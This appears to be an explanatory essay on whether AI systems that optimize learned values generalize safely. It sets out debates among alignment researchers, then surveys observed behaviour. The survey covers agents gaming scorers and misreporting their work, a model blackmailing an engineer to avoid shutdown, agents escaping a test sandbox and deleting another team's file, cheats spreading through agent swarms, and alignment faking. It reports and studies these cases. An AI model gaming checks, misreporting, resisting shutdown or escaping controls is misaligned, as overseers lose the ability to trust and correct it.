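Searching in small steps is not a safeguard by itself. Nguyen and colleagues' evolutionary search worked in much the same way and mostly produced abstract designs. Choosing among five suggestions a hundred times can make a plan up to 10⁷⁰ times as likely as it would be without selection. If Turner's planner is safer, it must be because its suggestions come from a model of sensible plans, or because it predicts consequences well enough to notice when a plan would fool it. The image search used only a classifier's score and had no way to check it.

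Shah thought the sketch looked like an ordinary planner that optimizes a score, and asked how it differed from the design that Turner rejects. Turner tried several definitions but was not satisfied with any. Turner's best answer was that training also shapes which plans come to mind, much as an animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans before they rate any. An agent that learned by obtaining diamonds has had no practice at devising tricks against its own diamond predictor. Shah agreed that training history matters, but pointed out that safety then depends on that history, which Turner had left out of the argument about the two designs.

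Another critic accepted Turner's account of most people most of the time, but not of people at their most effective. If the hard-working child moved temporarily to a tropical island for remote schooling, with a grandmother who baked cakes and never imposed discipline, the old habits would no longer fit. To keep studying, the child would have to recognise hard work as a personal value, make it an explicit goal and plan for distractions. Once a mind has summarised its values as explicit goals, it can pursue that summary too far. The critic gave the example of a kind person who turns decent impulses into utilitarianism and then does extreme things in its name. On this view, Turner describes a stage that minds pass through on the way to becoming maximizers.

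This objection seems stronger than Shah's request for a definition, because a powerful AI would often face situations that its learned habits don't fit. But it isn't conclusive, because an agent that summarizes its values can also remember that the summary is incomplete, and a reflective agent of the kind Turner describes would have a reason to do so.

### Values that are slightly off

An agent that never deceives itself can still value the wrong thing. Shah imagined a third child, who comes to value challenging work instead of hard work, and so enrols in increasingly hard courses and gets worse grades. Trainers who want an AI to value diamonds might similarly teach it the wrong value. If they reward it for a thought like "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" because that thought happened to lead to diamonds, the AI may later fill the universe with clear quartz.

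Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, similarly argued that if an AI's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, what the AI considers a brilliant way to make diamonds will look to the programmer like exploiting a loophole. Byrnes thought that Turner had left the programmer out of his account, which made this conflict seem to disappear.

Turner replied that values need not be perfect. An agent whose concern for diamonds lapses in a few odd situations can still make plenty of diamonds, whereas one bad error anywhere in a grader may mislead an agent that searches for the highest grade. But Turner accepted that some shifts in the relative strength of an agent's values would change its behaviour abruptly, and he regarded such shifts as a key source of danger. Shah thought it unclear whether an agent with its own values or one that pursues high grades copes better with imperfect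 training.

The exchange bears on Soares's remark about faces because the most face-like image could look wrong for two reasons. An agent that wants pictures of human faces might overrate a sheet of eyes and mouths. That would be a mistake by its own standards, and a reflective agent would try to avoid it. Alternatively, the agent might have learned a concept under which the sheet is the best possible face. Reflection would then make matters worse, because the agent would protect that concept as carefully as Turner's agent protects its interest in diamonds.

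Turner's argument gives good reason to doubt that every agent with a flawed score will seek out the flaws. It gives much less reason to think that an agent will learn the intended values, which is what Grace's evidence from faces was about.

### A realistic picture of the wrong thing

Cannell thought that Soares's image was the wrong thing to fear from an AI that plans in the way modern generators draw. Such a planner would be a diffusion model trained on sequences of events instead of pictures. A second network, which plays the part of the classifier in classifier guidance, would recognise sequences that reach a target. The planner would then draw plans according to

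p(plan | target) = p(plan) × p(target | plan) / p(target),

where p(plan) is how common a plan is among the sequences it trained on, and p(target | plan) is the recogniser's estimate that the plan reaches the target. More computing power makes the samples follow this formula more closely, but does not drive them toward ever higher scores from the recogniser.

The counterpart of a grotesque face would be an unrealistic plan, which would fail. Cannell worried about a system that pairs a strong generator with a weak recogniser. If asked for a picture of a happy person, such a system might return a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse. Cannell also thought this design escapes Erdil's limit on imitation, because the training sequences can come from a learned simulation of the world as well as from records of human behaviour.

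The distinction is sound, but sampling gives less protection than it seems to when the target is rare. Suppose one simulated plan in a billion really cures a disease, one in a million only makes the medical records show a cure, and the recogniser cannot tell the two apart. All of these plans are realistic, but the planner returns a false cure about 99.9% of the time. To bring that down to 50%, the recogniser would have to score false cures a thousandth as high as real ones.

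The formula can make a plan at most 1/p(target) times as common as it was before. Like a quantilizer's guarantee, this limit is weak when the target is very rare.

The base distribution may also shift. Cannell suggested including a prediction of the planner's own behaviour in the simulation, and acknowledged that this would increasingly bias the simulated plans toward the target unless designers adjusted for it. If they made no adjustment and each round of training started from the previous round's plans, after k rounds a plan's weight would be p(plan) × p(target | plan)ᵏ. As k grows, sampling plans by this weight approaches maximizing p(target | plan).

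Erdil answered that Cannell had misunderstood the example's purpose. People know that searching for the image a fixed discriminator rates highest would fail, so they do not do it. That failure illustrates the danger of connecting a powerful optimizer to a model that is reliable only on familiar inputs. Erdil also doubted that the image generators of 2022 would do what people wanted when a request was unusual enough. A general AI would have to handle much less familiar situations, with far more at stake.

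### Retraining the scorer

Cannell proposed handling unfamiliar situations by continuing to retrain the recogniser as the planner improves, and called a fixed recogniser something of a straw man. Developers could test the whole system in a simulated world before letting it act in the real one, and could generate and judge far more plans than they carry out. Cannell also took some encouragement from the history of image networks, which could recognise objects very well long before they could draw realistic ones. Judging plans may likewise be much easier than making them.

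Turner had considered a similar race between an improving actor and an improving grader, and was sceptical. Judging may be easier than producing when the producer is not working against the judge, but it need not be if the producer knows how the judge works and wants to deceive it. This objection applies to an actor that seeks high grades. It does not apply to Cannell's planner while the planner only samples, but it would apply to a planner that had drifted toward maximizing over many rounds of training.

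Retraining also requires someone to find out which plans were bad. In the false-cure example, patients who stay ill would soon reveal the recogniser's mistake, and a few corrections might fix it. If the harm appears only decades later, or if the plan prevents anyone from reporting it, the corrections will come too late or not at all. So Cannell's remedy works best for tasks where people get prompt and honest feedback.

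### The argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the pessimistic case in September 2025 in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, described it as a concise book for a broad audience. In November 2025, Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, summarized its core argument in roughly these steps:

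1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What an AI with such drives most wants is a world that people would find almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. Building one with current methods would therefore lead to an almost worthless world.

The argument no longer depends on Yudkowsky's old examples of a mind that lacks boredom. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current technology is unlikely to produce a mind that close to human values. He expects an AI to get some of its values roughly right on the training data, but he also expects that "their max outside the training distribution is way different from where you hoped". Soares had made the same point about faces.

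Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. In the environment where they evolved, human tastes led people to eat well and have children. Ice cream and condoms later showed how much those tastes differed from a desire for descendants. They conclude that new options expose differences that nobody could see before.

Current AIs behave strangely mostly in extreme cases. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that for a superintelligence "practically every choice becomes extreme", because its intelligence gives it options that no human or AI has had before. If they are right, staying near the base distribution would not help much, since a superintelligent agent would have few ordinary options to stay near.

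A critic of the book questioned the assumption that training leaves an AI's goals largely to chance. Experiments have found that separate training runs often reach solutions connected by a continuous path along which performance stays good. Networks trained on different data can also learn internal representations so similar that one network can use another's. If training is this regular, developers can study its flaws before the stakes become high.

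The same critic applied a version of Grace's argument to language models. A network trained on human writing produces similar writing, so nobody has to remember to include boredom. But the critic expected this advantage to shrink as developers rely less on human text and more on rewards, and thought that badly chosen rewards might eventually be fatal. On this view, the danger depends on a change in training methods that outsiders can partly observe, whereas the book's argument applies to anything like current techniques.

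A person can evidently believe that maximizing a face score gives a bad face without accepting the book's conclusion. Erdil defended Soares's example in 2022 and later wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. 80,000 Hours includes that essay in a list of critiques in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

### Recognising cats and creating the most cat-like image

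Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when the essay appeared, agrees with the book that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world, and finds it plausible that current methods give AIs alien motives. But Carlsmith argues that people need AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, not AIs whose long-term goals are safe to maximize.

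Rejecting an opportunity means judging an action rather than ranking possible futures. For example, someone with a rule against lying asks whether a statement is a lie, and keeps to the rule even if telling the truth now will lead to five lies later. They use the rule as a filter, discarding dishonest actions and choosing among the rest on other grounds. They don't look for the most honest action available.

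Carlsmith compares following a learned value to recognising cats in unfamiliar pictures, and maximizing one to creating the most cat-like picture possible. Recognition can succeed with a less accurate concept, because nothing is searching for the concept's errors. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses. Similarly, an AI might have a concept slightly different from honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and still refuse to lie whenever it matters.

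The essay also considers how to find out what an AI regards as the most cat-like picture. Asking an image generator for one gives quite reasonable cats. But an AI may not know the answer, just as people do not necessarily know what would taste best to them, so Carlsmith leans toward using gradients to search for the picture that a network is most confident is a cat. He is unsure which test is right, and how human the results would look if someone ran a similar search on people. The experiments on monkeys provide evidence about this only for single cells.

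Even an AI that tried to be as schmonest as possible would probably be odd but not dangerous. Power is useful for almost any goal that concerns the long-term future, so many different goals could lead an AI to seek it. But power does little to make an AI's present action more honest. Carlsmith therefore expects errors in a rule about actions to be less likely to cause a catastrophe than errors in a long-term goal.

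Carlsmith asks only that when an AI has a real chance to seize power, it follow instructions or at least go wrong in a way that isn't catastrophic. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares show that an AI's motives will not generalize perfectly, but do too little to show that those motives will fail catastrophically in such situations.

### A filter under pressure

A filter can come under optimization pressure if it blocks ways of achieving a goal the agent strongly pursues. Suppose an AI has instructions to make money without breaking the law, and its most profitable plans are all illegal. Its filter misses one in 10,000 of them, with independent errors. If the AI thinks of 100 such plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%, but with 100,000 it is almost certain. An AI that picks the most profitable plan that passes the filter will then break the law, even though the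 filter's error rate has not changed.

Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest difficulties for the approach. The other is deciding how much weight to give a rule. An AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it when enough is at stake, while one that gives it too much may go so far to avoid any chance of breaking it that the AI is no longer useful.

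The calculation suggests that the approach should work only for an AI with few routes to power. Carlsmith's proposal is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. These AIs would help with research on making their successors safe. Carlsmith still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on the alien motives of a full superintelligence, and wants to use the earlier AIs to find a better method before anyone has to.

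Carlsmith also disputes that an AI's choices must become extreme as it grows more capable. Developers might increase its abilities only in settings where it cannot seize power, and then test it thoroughly at the new level. They might also keep training it on a random sample of its real tasks, so that dangerous situations would resemble ones it had trained on. Like Cannell's retraining, both measures assume people can judge the AI's work well enough to correct it.

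Commenters on the essay raised two objections. The first was that an AI that cared only about reward would behave well in new situations as long as people could control it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do once they could not. The second was that trained-in rules would remain superficial. Training mostly rewards results, so the AI would use most of its intelligence to achieve them and would come to treat a possible order to stop as an obstacle. People keep to their principles partly because they see them as part of who they are, and current training may not give an AI anything similar.

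The objection about rules depends on how developers train AIs, so experiments can address it. The objection about control is harder to test, because the AI it describes would pass any test from which it could not escape. Carlsmith agrees that an AI might deceive its trainers like this, and treats such deception as a separate problem that developers must also solve.

### What each position predicts

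| Position | How a powerful agent uses a learned value | What to expect as AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner and Treutlein | It finds new routes to outcomes that people have not achieved. | Harmful side effects grow with the difficulty of the task. |
| Erdil | It can stay near human behaviour, or optimize beyond it. | Imitators keep human limits and mistakes. Optimizers fail on unfamiliar inputs. |
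| Turner | The value guides its search, and it tries not to fool itself. | Reflective agents avoid plans that exploit errors in their own judgement. |
| Shah | It pursues whatever training instilled, with or without a grader. | Some agents competently pursue a slightly wrong goal without fooling themselves. |
| Cannell | It samples realistic plans that a recogniser links to a target. | Failures look realistic, and become rarer if the recogniser keeps up with the planner. |
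| Yudkowsky and Soares | It pursues strange goals as far as its abilities allow. | Good behaviour ends once the AI has options very unlike those in training. |
| Carlsmith | Ideally, it uses the value to reject certain actions. | Imperfect motives can be safe while routes to power are few, and less so as they multiply. |

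## What language models and AI agents have been observed to do

Language models learn in two stages. The first is close to sampling, and the second is a step toward maximizing. In the first stage, a program shows the model a huge amount of human writing and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability it gives to each word that actually comes next. (The units are tokens, which may be parts of words.) To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The face generators that Grace described sample in much the same way.

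The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring attempts at a task more likely, as it does with image generators. The score may come from a reward model or from a short program that checks whether code passes its tests. After training, the model still draws its words at random, but from a distribution that training has shifted toward higher scores.

An invented example shows how quickly this can favour a shortcut. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task once in 1,000 attempts, and the cheat always passes the tests, while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. A simple form of reinforcement learning keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to imitate them. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by ten, so the share of attempts that cheat rises from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50% and then 91%, provided that honest work doesn't improve. Rare shortcuts spread more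 slowly on easier tasks. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, cheating takes about 66 rounds to reach 50%, instead of three.

### How well ordinary answers reflect human values

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future systems. He also compared what the model Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after learning more and reflecting at length. He thought choosing between the two sets of wishes would be a close call, but that he would probably pick Claude's. If he is right, the model's values are already about as good as another person's, which bears on Grace's idea that human values fill a region. But this is one researcher's impression of his own company's model, and nobody can compute either set of wishes.

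Agents look worse in records of everyday work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software, and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Erdil guessed that only one or two generated faces in a million look very unrealistic, so serious failures were at least 10,000 times as common in these sessions. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because a coding session involves many decisions and a face is a single draw. These agents had also gone through both stages of training, so the 2% rate does not measure imitation alone.

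Imitation can fail without any search for a high score. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer account also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have carried over from other parts of training, or the safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, might have left the model without guidance once it could use tools and act for itself.

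They concluded that the third explanation was largely right. In their account, the model read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as an AI in science fiction might. When they gave the AI in one dilemma a name other than Claude, it misbehaved more often. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour in their tests, although the stories were not about blackmail. Further reinforcement learning also improved behaviour, which it should not have done if the rewards had caused the misbehaviour.

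On this account, the blackmail was closer to a faithful sample of human writing than to the result of maximizing a score. The faces analogy makes this kind of failure easy to overlook, because nearly every picture in a collection of portraits shows an acceptable face. Human writing contains many villains, so a model that samples from it faithfully can still behave badly if its prompt leads it to imitate one.

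### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models should change how people view the older fears about values. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* asks whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now think alignment easier than they once did, given that GPT-4 follows instructions and keeps within moral constraints fairly well. The argument runs roughly like this:

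1. Part of the original problem was to specify human values in a form that a machine could use.
2. GPT-4 can apply an approximation of those values to ordinary situations.
3. GPT-4 is not dangerous, so people can obtain such an approximation before anyone builds a superintelligence.
4. This part of the problem is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers expected.

The third step matters because few people doubted that a superintelligence could work out what humans value. One sympathetic reader recalled that the difficulty in 2007 was extracting those values safely, since a system that could provide them would be too dangerous to ask.

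MIRI's standard answer is that an AI may know human values without caring about them, as Bensinger had argued in 2013. Barnett accepts this distinction, but it doesn't refute his narrower claim that people can now write down a usable target, whether or not they can make an AI pursue it. He asks readers above all not to take his post as claiming that MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values.

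Another commenter in the discussion did challenge it, arguing that specifications must be more exact as optimization power grows, so a description based on the values people consciously express would fail under optimization far stronger than a human's. Yudkowsky later made the same point when he remarked on values whose maximum lies far from where their designers hoped.

GPT-4's answers to moral questions are evidence that it can recognise human values in fairly ordinary cases, much as a classifier's accuracy on photographs is evidence that it can recognise faces. The answers support Barnett on the timing that worried the sceptics of 2022, but they give little information about the future that GPT-4 would rate highest. A direct test would be to search for descriptions of futures that a model rates far above all others, then have people study them carefully. But this would rely on people's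 ability to judge futures, which Fernandez and Erdil doubted.

OpenAI ran into a small version of this problem. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), one of the company's reward models scored answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures higher than similar answers that did not. A language model trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI then used that model's answers to train further models, several of which also mentioned creatures excessively.

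This is a closer parallel to the maximized face than most of what follows, because the score reflected a learned idea of a good answer and training exploited a flaw in it. The result was mild, in that the models wrote about goblins too often but did not produce the textual equivalent of a sheet of eyes and mouths. That fits the experiments on image generators, where optimization pressure tends to exaggerate a style at moderate levels before it destroys the picture.

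### Cheating on tasks

When a scoring program replaces the reward model, the flaws that training finds are often ways to cheat. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, often found OpenAI's model o3 raising its score without doing the work (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). One task asked for a fast program to run on a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to measure running time, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that any answer would match the right one.

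How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, or because those tasks are harder. The second explanation fits the invented example above, in which shortcuts spread fastest where honest work seldom succeeds.

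Older AI systems that exploited a score could not know that their behavior was unwanted. For instance, an often-cited system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners did not know what the objects in the game represented. But o3 apparently knew that its plan for the graphics program was unwanted. METR asked it ten times afterward whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably thought its cheating was what the user wanted.

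Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 19 of 20 when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, a difference that could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR knows of only one case of a human tester cheating in this way, even though testers could earn more money by scoring higher. However, they also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

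Instructions worked better in a later and larger study. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs when they had no warning, for example by searching the internet for a published solution, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the computers that ran the test, which looks like Carlsmith's "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

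### Cheating rates in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages results over 25 scenarios. According to a news report by Faisal (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

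| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which is far too wide a spread to be chance, and models from a single company differ severalfold. Leading developers all rely on reinforcement learning, so training for reward does not lead to a fixed amount of cheating. The amount evidently depends a great deal on how developers design the rewards and what else they train for. This gives some support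 to the view that people can keep correcting an imperfect score.

A rate of 0.8% is still eight runs in every thousand, and companies run agents in large groups. Faisal also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

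When AI agents work in groups, a cheat that one agent discovers can spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record of past work, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

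In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If each agent independently had a 2% chance of thinking of a cheat, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 256 would think of one. A group that shares its successes therefore searches more thoroughly than any member does alone.

### Whose score a cheating agent raises

Soares's challenge concerned an agent that looks for whatever best fits its own learned concept. The scorer that o3 exploited was a program METR's staff had written, not o3's own idea of good work. When METR asked, o3 correctly recognized that the plan was not what the user wanted. An agent that chose plans by how well they fitted o3's concept of what the user wanted would have rejected this one. The example therefore supports the objection that an AI may know what people want without acting on it, but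 it does not show a learned value failing at its maximum.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute complicate this reading. The institute counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested did this, and that when testers asked them about it afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. Some of these models may have a slightly wrong concept of acceptable work, which would be closer to Soares's case. Or they may have misdescribed their own behaviour. We can't tell which from their answers alone.

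It is also unclear whether cheating agents maximize anything. METR points out that o3 receives no reward for its score in these tests. It probably cheats because cheating was rewarded in similar situations during training. That is the kind of habit Turner describes, though an unwelcome one, and an agent can have it without aiming for the highest score.

The amount of search is small as well. If 1,200 agents each tried 1,000 plans and kept the best of all of them, the KL divergence from their ordinary behaviour would be about 13. A search that starts from random noise and fixes 1,000 of an image's numbers, each with 256 possible values, produces a divergence of about 5,500. The searches that found meaningless images with near-certain scores could adjust far more numbers. Reinforcement learning can search harder than agents comparing plans, but it too works mostly with behaviour that the model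 already tries occasionally. The cheating of 2025 and 2026 thus comes from a weak search against crude scores. It shows that flaws are easy to find in a hastily written score, but it is much weaker evidence of how a better-learned score would hold up under a far stronger search.

### Whether trained values carry over

What a model learns from rewards can affect its behavior well beyond the rewarded task. In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, reported that they had taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also pretended to share its trainers' goals in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of runs on another, although nobody had trained it to do either.

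A model that only maximized test scores would have had no obvious reason to do these things. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that actions carry associations, so a model rewarded for what it recognises as bad behaviour learns to behave badly in general. The researchers' remedy fits this explanation. When they changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but the cheating no longer led to the other misbehaviour. Mowshowitz expects the remedy to work for more capable models, though not completely for a sufficiently advanced one.

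So the model seems to have generalized as an imitator would, by acting like the kind of character that cheats. This is a problem for developers who reward cheating by mistake, but it suggests that good behaviour might spread in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across fictional dilemmas about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

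They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data of this kind lowered it to about 1%. They then tried less similar examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These worked as well as the largest of the earlier sets with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate was 19%.

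Training on scenarios resembling the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test without improving behaviour on separate audits, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such scenarios, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on similar scenarios, so its score is weak evidence about its values.

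Optimizing for test scores does not always make the scores misleading. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that improved results on public tests of ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not optimized for, in long conversations designed to expose misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods that 28 experienced researchers had developed in up to eight hours. But the search was modest, and people already knew how to measure the faults.

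*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is less favourable overall. Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this and include a clear failure of the same kind. Together, the two sources suggest that values can carry over to new situations when training conveys the reasons behind them, but that developers cannot yet count on it. The success with advice is one case, measured mainly on invented dilemmas.

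More tests like these still would not directly show how a model behaves when it could actually succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls such situations "dangerous inputs". Developers can let a model fail in a fictional office, find out why and retrain it, but they cannot do the same with dangerous inputs. They have to infer how the model would behave there from how it behaves where its mistakes are survivable. A model that advised people well and then behaved well itself has carried good behavior from one kind of situation to another, but a real opportunity to seize power may be a much bigger change.
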